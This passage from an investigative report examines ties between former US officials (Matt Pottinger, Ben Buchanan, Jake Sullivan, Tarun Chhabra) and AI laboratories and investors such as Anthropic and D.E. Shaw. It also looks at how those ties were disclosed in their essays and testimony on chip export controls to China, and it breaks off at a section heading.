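Pottinger took a hard line on China long before he wrote with Amodei. He joined the National Security Council in 2017 as senior director for Asia and became deputy national security adviser two years later. During his tenure, the administration started a trade war with China and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies. H.R. McMaster, his former boss, said Pottinger "conceptualized and drove" the most important change in American foreign policy since the Cold War, according to The Marathon Initiative's *Matt Pottinger*. Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, the year Pottinger left office, so these views cannot have come from the company.

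Pottinger's tie to Garnaut goes back further. They met at the White House in July 2017 and talked for three hours. After Garnaut became a consultant in 2019, he sent Pottinger his reports and suggested that he join the firm once he left government. So Pottinger had a possible future employer while he was still making China policy, although he and Garnaut had found that they agreed about China two years before the firm existed.

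The chip controls began during Trump's first term, but no source found so far describes Pottinger's part in them. Accounts of his time in office also do not mention how fast he thought AI would improve. The prediction for 2027 probably came from Amodei, whose company has kept using the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" for AI of this kind and wrote in 2026 that it "may be close at hand". If working with Anthropic changed Pottinger's mind, it was more likely about the urgency of AI than about the threat from China.

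### His testimony in January 2026

Pottinger testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, shortly after Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reports that the United States would get 25 percent of the profits in return. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) compared the decision to selling China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He said the chips would help the Chinese military with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and autonomous drones, among other things.

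Pottinger spent most of his statement on arguments he thought had misled the administration. One was Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds" behind America in AI. In response, Pottinger cited a leading scientist at Alibaba, who had just estimated a chance of 20 percent or less that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the shortage of computing power. He also cited an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

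Pottinger also disputed the argument that China would become "addicted" to American chips and stop trying to make its own. He quoted an official of China's semiconductor association as saying that imports would not weaken the country's determination to innovate. He added that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014.

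Those subsidies suggest that selling chips to China would not make it give up on its own industry, but a ban might still make it try harder. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls existed.

Pottinger urged Congress to reverse the decision and to press the Netherlands and Japan to limit their sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This advice clearly favoured American AI laboratories, though he did not mention Anthropic. He argued partly on commercial grounds, saying that the sales would help subsidised Chinese companies compete with "American AI developers and cloud-service providers" and put hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment at risk.

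The testimony could also have hurt Pottinger. He criticised a decision by a president he had worked for, though he was careful to suggest that Trump "may not be aware" of the damage. Some of Garnaut Global's hedge fund clients very probably owned shares in Nvidia, which would lose a potential source of growth if Congress took his advice. Oren Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, gave similar advice at the same hearing. Cass said that America should deny its adversaries advanced computing power, and that he had copied that message word for word from the Trump administration.

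### What the committee was told about his firm

The title page of Pottinger's testimony lists FDD and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University as his affiliations, but not Garnaut Global. The witness list in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) describes him only as a former deputy national security adviser. FDD's web page *Matt Pottinger* mentions a consultancy he ran before he joined the government, but not Garnaut Global, which he joined afterwards.

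Pottinger declared on his disclosure form for a February 2023 hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that he was a fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject, Garnaut Global LLC. He did not have to explain what the firm does or who pays it, and the biography he attached did not mention it. Even so, he disclosed more than many witnesses do. Responsible Statecraft found that most think tank witnesses at the Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 worked for organisations that took money from foreign governments, and that over half of those witnesses did not disclose any of that funding.

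Pottinger's form for the January 2026 hearing has not been found, so it is unclear whether he named Garnaut Global again. If he was still its chief executive, his 2023 answer suggests that he should have named it, since a firm that advises technology companies on China has an obvious interest in a hearing about chip sales. The form would not have required him to mention his article with Amodei, because co-writing it did not make him a fiduciary of Anthropic.

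## Ben Buchanan: from White House AI adviser to adviser to Anthropic

Ben Buchanan helped create the chip controls that Pottinger and Amodei wanted to tighten. He worked in the White House throughout Joe Biden's presidency, later as special adviser for AI, and was advising Anthropic by the end of May 2025. This gives him a direct tie to a frontier laboratory, which Pottinger is not known to have. Later that year he published an essay in Foreign Affairs on what the government should do for AI companies. He also co-wrote a New York Times article with Pottinger opposing the sale of advanced chips to China.

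### Career and the start of the Anthropic role

Buchanan started out as a scholar of hacking and published books on it in 2017 and 2020. He taught at Georgetown University and directed the CyberAI Project at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Ben Buchanan*. In 2021 he moved to the White House, where he was a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. He also coordinated the administration's work on AI as special adviser, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies.

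Buchanan's work for Anthropic seems to have begun in the spring of 2025. That March, the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him for the New York Times podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein gave Buchanan's lack of any connection to an AI laboratory as one reason for inviting him, telling listeners that he was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" (quoted in Belshaw, *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*). On 30 May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Buchanan had been working for Anthropic "on safety and other issues".

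No public record found so far shows whether Anthropic pays Buchanan in fees or shares. Albergotti's wording suggests that the role is paid but does not establish it, and Buchanan has said only that he does "some advising".

Albergotti's report, which relied on unnamed sources, also said that Buchanan had opposed the Trump administration's deal to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It is unclear whether he did so for Anthropic or because the deal undid a policy he had helped to write. White House officials, already annoyed by Anthropic's lobbying, complained at one meeting about its hiring of former Biden staff, so the company's links to people like Buchanan hurt it politically.

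Advisory work is easy for outsiders to miss. In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, published a tracker of former Biden officials in the AI industry. Its researchers looked for employees and board members of AI companies (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026), so their search left out outside advisers.

### What the "grand bargain" would give AI companies

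Foreign Affairs published *The AI Grand Bargain: What America Needs to Win the Innovation Race*, by Buchanan and Tantum Collins, in its November/December 2025 issue. Collins had worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2023 to 2025. He and Buchanan argued that American companies led the world in AI but would lose ground to China without help that only a government could give. In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

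| Request | Who gains | Cost or condition for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and grid connections for data centres | Laboratories, cloud providers, power companies | They pay for the new energy supply |
| Easier entry for foreign scientists and students | Laboratories, universities, the immigrants | Little or none |
| State help against foreign spies | Laboratories with valuable models | Strict security standards, if they do national security work |
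| Defence and intelligence purchases of frontier AI | Laboratories that sell to the government | Staff time, and limits on uses such as domestic surveillance |
| More voluntary safety testing | The public, and laboratories that want government expertise | Time, and early access to some unreleased models |

Buchanan and Collins's most urgent request concerned energy. They cited an estimate by Anthropic that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses today. They also wrote that China had installed over 90 gigawatts of clean energy capacity in some months. They wanted governments to connect data centres to the grid faster and to shorten environmental assessments that can take years.

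Anthropic would clearly benefit from faster construction. Both it and OpenAI had pushed for quicker federal permits for data centres, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). People who live near the sites could be worse off. The same newsletter describes a Meta data centre in Newton County, Georgia, that uses roughly 500,000 gallons of water a day, about a tenth of the county's total. Buchanan and Collins acknowledged that there were good reasons for some of the delays, but did not weigh local harms of this kind.

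They also wrote that companies, not citizens, should pay for the energy. This is only a weak statement against interest, even though it would cost Anthropic and its cloud suppliers money. According to the essay, AI companies had already shown that they would pay more for clean power, and Amazon's chief executive had called power the "single biggest constraint" on progress. A laboratory loses more by going without electricity than by paying a high price for it. Following the warning against moving advanced AI training to Gulf states would hurt the industry more, since it would close off a quick source of power.

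The request on immigration has the widest range of beneficiaries. Buchanan and Collins cited a Georgetown study finding that 70 percent of top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. They criticised a new $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. They also cited a preliminary forecast that American universities would lose 30 to 40 percent of their international enrolment in 2025. Buchanan's university and every laboratory would gain from a reversal. Many economists and university leaders with no AI clients want the same thing, so one can infer very little from this request about his tie to Anthropic.

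Help against espionage would be worth more to Anthropic in particular. Chinese companies short of computing power would want its model weights and its methods for getting more out of its chips. Buchanan and Collins wanted the government to share intelligence about hacking attempts, help vet foreign recruits and advise on security. Taxpayers would pay to protect private property, although the country would also benefit from that protection if a stolen model could help an enemy.

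In exchange, companies that do national security work would have to meet "stringent standards" like those for other defence contractors. This is the largest burden the essay proposes. Anthropic would have to comply, because it already had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The rule might cost Anthropic money, but Buchanan also advises cybersecurity companies, which could gain customers if laboratories had to improve their defences.

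Defence purchases would bring the clearest commercial benefit. Buchanan and Collins wrote that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies "must procure and use" frontier systems, with hands-on help from companies' engineers. They compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany mastered first. The Pentagon had signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, a few months before the essay appeared. In an interview recorded late that year, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan asked how soon the agencies could use a new Google or Anthropic model after its release, including on classified systems. He wanted an equivalent of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built America's nuclear navy, to force the change through.

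Buchanan and Collins asked less of the industry on safety testing than Anthropic had already accepted. They wanted a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models with companies' consent. Anthropic had been the only major laboratory to support SB 53, a binding California transparency law, according to Fortune (2025). Buchanan and Collins would accept "sweeping regulations" if AI ever lets a single user cause a catastrophe, even if that meant slower innovation.

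Buchanan's loyalty to his own record may also have biased the essay. Biden had signed an order to speed up data centre construction, made visas easier for AI specialists to get, told the security agencies to adopt AI and set up the testing centre under an earlier name. Buchanan and Collins praised these policies and faulted Trump for neglecting or reversing many of them. Their request on espionage is the only major one for which they cited no Biden policy, and Buchanan was writing about cybersecurity long before he had clients. He could have written most of the essay to defend his work in government, even if he had never advised Anthropic.

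Because Buchanan advised Anthropic, his essay criticising Trump on energy, immigration and chips was also awkward for the company. It was unlikely to help Amodei, who in October 2025 was trying to calm a dispute with David Sacks, the White House's senior AI adviser. Amodei stressed Anthropic's government contracts, its support for Trump's AI action plan and its hiring of former Trump officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

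### Two disclosures of the same tie

The Foreign Affairs essay disclosed Buchanan's tie to Anthropic a few pages in. Directly after giving the company's estimate of the power AI would need, it added in brackets: "One of us, Buchanan, advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic." The magazine had disclosed Schmidt's defence investments in the same way a year earlier, but without naming any company. The author note at the front gave only Buchanan's university post and his time in the White House, so a reader who skimmed or went straight to the section on defence could have missed the tie.

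*Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (Buchanan and Pottinger, 2025) appeared in the New York Times in mid-December, a week after Trump said he would let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The two former officials rejected the government's planned fee on the sales because national security "shouldn't ever have a price". Citing testimony by Trump's own officials, they wrote that China would make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while the United States, Taiwan and other democracies would make more than 10 million better ones. By their figures, China would produce only 1 to 3 percent as much computing power as American companies, so importing H200s would make a large difference.

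A note at the top of the article described Buchanan only as a former White House adviser. A note at the end added that he was "an adviser to A.I. and cybersecurity companies" but did not name Anthropic.

Naming Anthropic mattered more in the Times than in Foreign Affairs, because Nvidia and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the question. A reader who knew only that Buchanan advised "A.I. companies" could not tell whether his clients would gain or lose from his advice, and might even have assumed that he was writing against their interests. Buchanan had already allowed Foreign Affairs to name Anthropic, so secrecy probably does not explain the omission. Whoever wrote the shorter disclosure, the Times editors could have found the fuller one with a quick search. They did name Garnaut Global as Pottinger's firm, which The Wall Street Journal had left out in January.

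Supporters of the sales also had serious arguments. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the exports would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, fund American research and keep China's AI companies dependent on American technology. It also opposed the fee, but because the fee would undermine those benefits. Senator Warren, who had pursued Schmidt over his conflicts of interest, condemned the sales on much the same grounds as Buchanan and Pottinger, which shows that people could reach that view without a tie to Anthropic.

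When he mentioned an Anthropic paper on Chinese hacking in the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan volunteered that he advised the company and said he had played no part in the paper. The disclosure came late for listeners judging his advice on chip controls and on getting new models into the Pentagon, because he had already spoken at length about both.

Some hosts and institutions did not mention Buchanan's advisory work for Anthropic. The Hoover Institution's *Doubling Down on a China AI Chips Policy* (2025), a notice promoting the Times article, described him only as a former White House adviser. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, listed him as the speaker at a January 2026 event on national security and AI policy. One of the questions in its announcement concerned the role of frontier laboratories. The center's biography of him mentions no advisory work. He may have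 told the audience about his work for Anthropic himself.

### The funding chain behind the Georgetown centre

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, raised a different objection, about Buchanan's time in government. Its investigation, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to link him to an investor in Anthropic.

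The investor was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Between 2019 and 2021 the foundation gave CSET $97 million, almost all of the centre's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Around that time Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House. He then hired Buchanan from the centre to help with AI policy.

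Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside bodies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month. The public therefore ultimately paid for his work, which weakens the case against him. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices* explains that, under other arrangements, non-profits can use their own money to pay people working in government. That raises a more serious conflict, since the official depends on an outside funder while making policy.

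If Buchanan expected to return to CSET, he might still have had an interest in keeping its funder happy. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers the financial interests of an official's employer, but would not normally cover a separate investment by one of the employer's donors. The arrangement could therefore be lawful and still worry people who think a few donors have too much influence over AI policy.

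Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had made that broader complaint in July 2024, when he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce and Transportation departments about people they had brought in under the Act to carry out Biden's executive order on AI. According to the Examiner, Cruz named Moskovitz and said there were "reasonable concerns" that such fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He accused large AI companies of using the administration to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

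The White House said that agencies had completed every action the order required by April 2024, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. As part of his case, Cruz inferred from this that outside fellows must have done much of the work, but existing civil servants could also have done it. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reported that he asked the agencies for information about any such fellows, so he was still looking for evidence when he made the charge.

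Cruz's criticism also fits Buchanan's best-known policy, the chip controls, poorly. Cruz was attacking regulation. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he told the National Science Foundation that the order would chill innovation and protect established companies. The chip controls were a separate measure, and Buchanan worked at the White House, not at any of the four agencies. Cruz came closer to Buchanan's case that September, when he asked Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, to explain RAND's part in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

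Buchanan told the Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. He answers the question of legality well, but he does not address whether donors affect which experts the government can hire by choosing which ones to fund.

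The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that the funding did not show that anyone had dictated Buchanan's opinions. It did not mention that he had since become an adviser to Anthropic, a far more direct tie than Moskovitz's donations. That September, the Examiner extended the argument to other organisations in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

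### Whether the views came before the money

Buchanan was writing about the strategic importance of chips before Anthropic existed. In the summer of 2020 he published "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" in Foreign Affairs. He told ChinaTalk that the article urged policymakers to shift their focus from data to computing power. Neither Anthropic's commercial interests nor Moskovitz's shares in the company can explain that article.

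Open Philanthropy's influence is harder to rule out, because the foundation was already paying for most of CSET's work. It could affect policy without telling Buchanan what to think. By funding a large centre for people who took AI seriously as a security issue, it gave them time to develop their ideas and made them easier for a new administration to find.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical evidence for his view was a 2020 paper by Amodei and others who later started Anthropic. It set out scaling laws, which describe mathematically how AI performance improves with more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, gave him further evidence. The paper's argument seems to have persuaded him on its merits, and its prediction has held up well since.

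He and a small group of colleagues, including Collins, spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip controls through government. The administration imposed them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Anthropic was less than two years old. Officials justified the controls by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and Buchanan says the policy made sense whether or not AGI was coming. Nvidia and other large companies objected. He told ChinaTalk that corporate lobbying is partly legitimate but can damage national security, and that his team had mostly resisted it. His example was a company that the controls would hurt, but laboratories that would benefit also had an interest in the policy.

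Buchanan says his position on China was "always maximalist" and that others in the White House had to balance it against other concerns. He would have restricted advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment sooner. He recalled this while advising Anthropic, so it deserves some caution, but the 2020 article and the 2022 controls both support it. His expectations for AI did not obviously change with the new role either. Around the time Klein introduced him as independent of the laboratories, he already thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

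The dates are less favorable to Buchanan in the case of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Albergotti called him one of its key architects. By then Anthropic was a large company that wanted strict export controls, and Buchanan was about to leave government. The Examiner blurred the distinction between this rule and the 2022 policy when it wrote that Trump had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". Trump withdrew the diffusion rule but left much of the 2022 policy in place.

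Given his earlier record, Buchanan would probably have supported the diffusion rule anyway. No public evidence shows that he discussed a role with Anthropic while in office, but neither he nor the company has disclosed when those discussions began. Talks during his time in office could have required him to step aside from matters affecting Anthropic.

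## Jake Sullivan and the hedge fund D.E. Shaw

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser and now teaches at Harvard. He has written two essays on technology and China for Foreign Affairs and is a paid consultant to the hedge fund D.E. Shaw. It is harder to tell which policies would help D.E. Shaw than which would help Buchanan's client, a single laboratory, because D.E. Shaw has money in chipmakers, software companies and laboratories, which often want different things from the government.

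### Sullivan's work since leaving the White House

Sullivan joined the Harvard Kennedy School on 1 April 2025, ten weeks after leaving office, as its first Kissinger Professor of the Practice of Statecraft and World Order. The school's announcement, *Former US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, does not name a donor. Robert Kuttner, co-founder of the progressive magazine The American Prospect, wrote that Ray Dalio of the hedge fund Bridgewater endowed the chair. Dalio has urged Trump to reach a trade deal with China. Sullivan's tie to Dalio is weak, since a donor who has already endowed a chair has little influence over the professor.

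Sullivan teaches a course at the Harvard Kennedy School on how governments are responding to AI. The course description covers public investment, export controls and safety rules, and refers to "what both see as an AI race" between the United States and China.

Harvard Kennedy School also publishes its professors' main outside activities. The list on its *Jake Sullivan* page includes consulting for D.E. Shaw and talks for Siemens and for Citadel, another hedge fund firm. The school warns that some listed activities are unpaid, so the list alone does not show that D.E. Shaw pays Sullivan.

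Sullivan's income is better documented because his wife, Maggie Goodlander, is a member of Congress and has to report its sources. Her *Financial Disclosure Report* (Goodlander, 2026) lists D.E. Shaw as a source of his earned income in 2025. It gives no amount, but it gives none for his Harvard salary either. It does give amounts for his speeches, which total about $560,000 before agency fees. Those who paid for the speeches included the consultancy McKinsey and two private equity firms, but no AI laboratory.

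Goodlander also listed consulting for "Singum Global Advisors". This is presumably Signum Global Advisors, whose founder helps financial institutions anticipate government policy, according to Amherst College's *Charles Myers*. Signum is missing from the Harvard page, which covers only "key" activities and perhaps a different period. The couple reported no shares in individual AI companies. Their closest investment is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which includes Nvidia. One of Goodlander's trusts held between $1 million and $5 million of the fund.

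Sullivan had also been a consultant before he joined the Biden administration, and his government disclosure form (Sullivan, 2021) listed a position at Macro Advisory Partners, a London firm. The American Prospect reported that his consulting firm's structure could keep him from knowing which clients received his advice. A White House spokesperson told the magazine that none of his clients had been governments or sovereign wealth funds. Another former consultant in the administration dismissed the magazine's questions about such work by saying, "People have to earn a living," which is a weaker defence for someone with a Harvard salary.

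### The essay with Tal Feldman

Foreign Affairs published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) on 27 January 2026, and the website Kritik Bakış (2026) later reprinted it. Tal Feldman is a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. He and Sullivan argued that confident advice about AI usually depends on hidden assumptions about the future. They proposed making these explicit with three questions:

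- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence that can improve itself, or will it stall for a long period and stay uneven?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or does it plan to imitate other countries' systems and spread cheap versions?

Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice for Washington |
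|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achievable | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls as far as possible, discuss mutual restraint |
| 2 | Achievable | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Achievable | Easy | Racing | Keep racing, but build up defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| 4 | Achievable | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences, or consider holding back |
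| 5 | Not for now | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term, keep chip controls, adopt AI widely |
| 6 | Not for now | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and spread the benefits |
| 7 | Not for now | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly, and rely less on chip controls |
| 8 | Not for now | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

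Sullivan and Feldman did not say which world they thought most likely. They advised officials to choose one as a base case, test each policy against it, and check how the policy would fare in the most dangerous worlds. They said officials should favour policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed. They also said the government should have a plan ready for all eight worlds, and intelligence agencies should watch for signs of which one is emerging.

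Chip controls illustrate the method. They are vital in World 1 but nearly useless in World 3 if China has good chips of its own. In World 7, they could backfire in extreme cases. In a February PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan said that the heads of several major American laboratories believe they are in World 1. He also found it credible that catching up would be easy, because Chinese companies can use distillation to copy American models.

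The method is a good way to find out why two people disagree about AI policy. But without probabilities for the eight worlds, an official cannot use it to decide on a policy that helps in one world and does damage in another.

Sullivan and Feldman thought a few priorities would hold in most of their scenarios, including computing power, energy, research and skilled immigration. AI companies want much the same things. Sullivan and Feldman also called for risk management and warned that companies' incentives do not always match the country's interests. Some laboratories, for example, would prefer to train large models overseas, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser.

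They described many American policies as an "implicit subsidy" for the AI industry and wrote that export controls had raised the value of American and allied companies by holding back their competitors. They also wrote that senior officials could influence investment simply by calling AI a national priority. Sullivan had been one of those officials, and a hedge fund would have good reason to pay for his view of what future officials will do.

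Neither Sullivan's essay in Foreign Affairs nor its author note mentions D.E. Shaw, which was paying him. The note gives his Harvard post and his time as national security adviser. Foreign Affairs had disclosed Schmidt's and Buchanan's business ties in brackets within their essays. The editors may not have known about Sullivan's client, or may have thought a hedge fund less relevant than a laboratory or a defence company.

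### Kuttner's criticism

Kuttner criticised the arrangement in The American Prospect in March 2026. He thought Sullivan could well be a very senior official in the next Democratic administration, and suggested that D.E. Shaw was paying to be able to call such a person when it needed him. He was puzzled that a firm famous for trading on mathematical formulas would otherwise want a foreign policy expert.

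His main concern was that Sullivan might hold back. He wrote that it was hard not to "pull your punches just a bit" while advising major private players and waiting for a return to government. He thought Sullivan's essay with Feldman read like an options paper, as if Sullivan were "keeping his own options open, too". Feldman had called plainly for strong regulation in other articles.

Kuttner cited Larry Summers as a precedent. Summers, a former Treasury secretary, disclosed that D.E. Shaw had paid him $5.2 million for about a day's work a week just before he became President Obama's chief economic adviser. This does not show what the firm pays Sullivan.

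Kuttner also suggested a benign explanation, that Sullivan may simply want to learn about AI by teaching a course and advising an investor, and that the firm may learn from him in return. Kuttner called the arrangement "normal revolving-door stuff" and clearly preferred Sullivan to Trump's AI advisers. But he wanted Sullivan to give up outside retainers, and noted that other Biden officials, such as the former competition regulator Lina Khan, had taken no corporate work.

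Kuttner asked the Kennedy School, Harvard's press office and Sullivan's assistant about Sullivan's pay, and all declined to answer. Searches found no public reply from Sullivan to the article, and no account from him or D.E. Shaw of what his work for the firm involves.

The essay's caution is weak evidence that Sullivan was holding back. A national security adviser's job is largely to set out options for a president, and the essay recommends its method to the National Security Council, which Sullivan used to run. Kuttner also underrated Sullivan's experience when he wrote that Sullivan had no history of expertise on AI. Sullivan told PBS that his staff had sent him regular memos on the Chinese company DeepSeek for more than a year before its models became famous. He also spent nearly a year negotiating an agreement with China that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

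A few weeks after Kuttner's article, Sullivan took much clearer positions in a second Foreign Affairs essay, *The Tech High Ground* (2026). He opposed any loosening of chip controls and called for federal research funding to return to the high levels of the 1960s, tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles and semiconductors, and standard tests of AI systems before release. He also rejected the idea of a "race to a finish line" as misleading, because the contest with China has no end date. Before either essay appeared, the political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, had grouped Sullivan with Pottinger and Amodei as believers that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, but Sullivan does not commit himself to that view in either essay.

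Some of these proposals could help companies that D.E. Shaw invests in. Simpler military procurement might bring Palantir more business, and government finance for American technology abroad could help Microsoft and Nvidia. Sullivan also criticised Wall Street for neglecting factories in favour of software, but his remedy included tax credits and loan guarantees for investors. The author note again left out D.E. Shaw, although Kuttner had already pointed out the tie.

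### Sullivan's opposition to chip sales

In December 2025, after Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Sullivan told The New York Times, "This decision is nuts." Kuttner's article does not mention this remark, which is the best test of his suspicion. Phillips-Robins (2025), who quoted it in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, wrote that the H200 was about 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip. He also cited an estimate that China would probably buy more than two million H200s within a year if Washington set no limit.

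Sales on that scale would be very good for Nvidia, which Kuttner names as D.E. Shaw's top investment, followed closely by Microsoft, Palantir and the chipmaker AMD. So Sullivan was attacking a decision that would help one of his client's major holdings. Goodlander's report covers 2025, so Sullivan had very probably started the consulting by then. He repeated the objection on PBS in February and in his second essay. In October 2026 he still credited chips for most of America's lead in AI, which he put at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

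This is good evidence that D.E. Shaw's stake in Nvidia did not decide what Sullivan said about exports. But he probably risked little by making the statement. The Biden administration had imposed the controls while he was national security adviser, so he was defending his own record. Criticising Trump was also unlikely to hurt his chances of a post under the next Democratic president.

It is also unclear whether the statement went against D.E. Shaw's interests as a whole. The firm's venture capital arm helped lead the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI (2026) announced in March. Its lawyers, Arnold & Porter (2026), reported that it had also co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic and joined a $65 billion one that closed in May. Both laboratories would benefit if their Chinese rivals had fewer chips. The investments with known dates came after Sullivan's December remark, so they cannot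 explain it. But by the time his second essay appeared, a ban on chip sales would have hurt one part of the firm's portfolio and helped another.

Even a full list of the firm's shares would not show how it stood to gain or lose, because hedge funds also bet that share prices will fall, by selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. The quarterly reports that large American investment managers file list many of the shares they own but not these bets. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of Nvidia and has bet $100 million against a group of other chipmakers. If news from China lifts Nvidia by 4 percent and the others by 5 percent, the fund gains $4 million on Nvidia and loses $5 million on the bet, so it is down $1 million even though its largest disclosed holding has risen. Kuttner does not give the size or date of D.E. Shaw's stakes, and nothing public shows what bets the firm held against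 them.

D.E. Shaw may not care which policy the government adopts, as long as it can predict the decision. An adviser who correctly expects the government to approve chip sales is useful to an investor even if he thinks the sales are a mistake. If the firm is instead paying for access to a future official, or for general advice on world politics, it doesn't need him to take any particular position in public.

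A better test would be a policy that lowered the value of most AI companies at once, probably including Nvidia, Microsoft and the laboratories. Strict regulation or an agreed slowdown might do this. Sullivan's views on both are moderate. He told PBS that the government should not hold back the private sector unnecessarily, but also that it was risky to concentrate so much power in a few companies that answer to shareholders. At Harvard in October, he said that perhaps the most important race was to avoid "a race to the bottom" on safety. He expected the United States and China to negotiate eventually, but did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing the most advanced AI.

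A former official might say all this because he was softening his views slightly for a client, or because he was cautious. Knowing when the consulting began and whether it covers AI or export controls would help show which is more likely. Sullivan could disclose both without revealing his fee.

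## Officials who went to work for laboratories and venture funds

Sullivan and Buchanan advise companies while holding university posts. Other former officials have taken jobs at the laboratories. Employment is easier to see than a consulting contract, and it is a stronger tie because an employee usually speaks for the company.

| Person | Last government post | Left | Laboratory post | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
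| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology and national security, National Security Council | 2025 | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | By mid-2025 |
| James Baker | Director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | 2025 | Strategist-in-residence, Anthropic | May 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | September 2026 | Senior counselor for national security modernization, OpenAI | November 2026 |

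No public record found so far shows what the three earn or whether they own shares in the companies.

### Chhabra's job at Anthropic

Chhabra led the Biden administration's work on export controls and other parts of its technology competition with China, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Around mid-2025, a Daily Beast gossip item, *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, described him as a recent Anthropic hire and listed several other former Biden aides at the company.

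He explained the job in the summer of 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He tries to prepare policymakers for what Anthropic expects AI to do next, and to get the best technology to the US government and its allies. The second task is close to sales. Sasha Baker, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon who does the same job at OpenAI, described her work in similar terms. When officials ask either of them how soon a dangerous capability will arrive, they are asking someone who would also like their agency as a customer.

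### What he asked the Senate for

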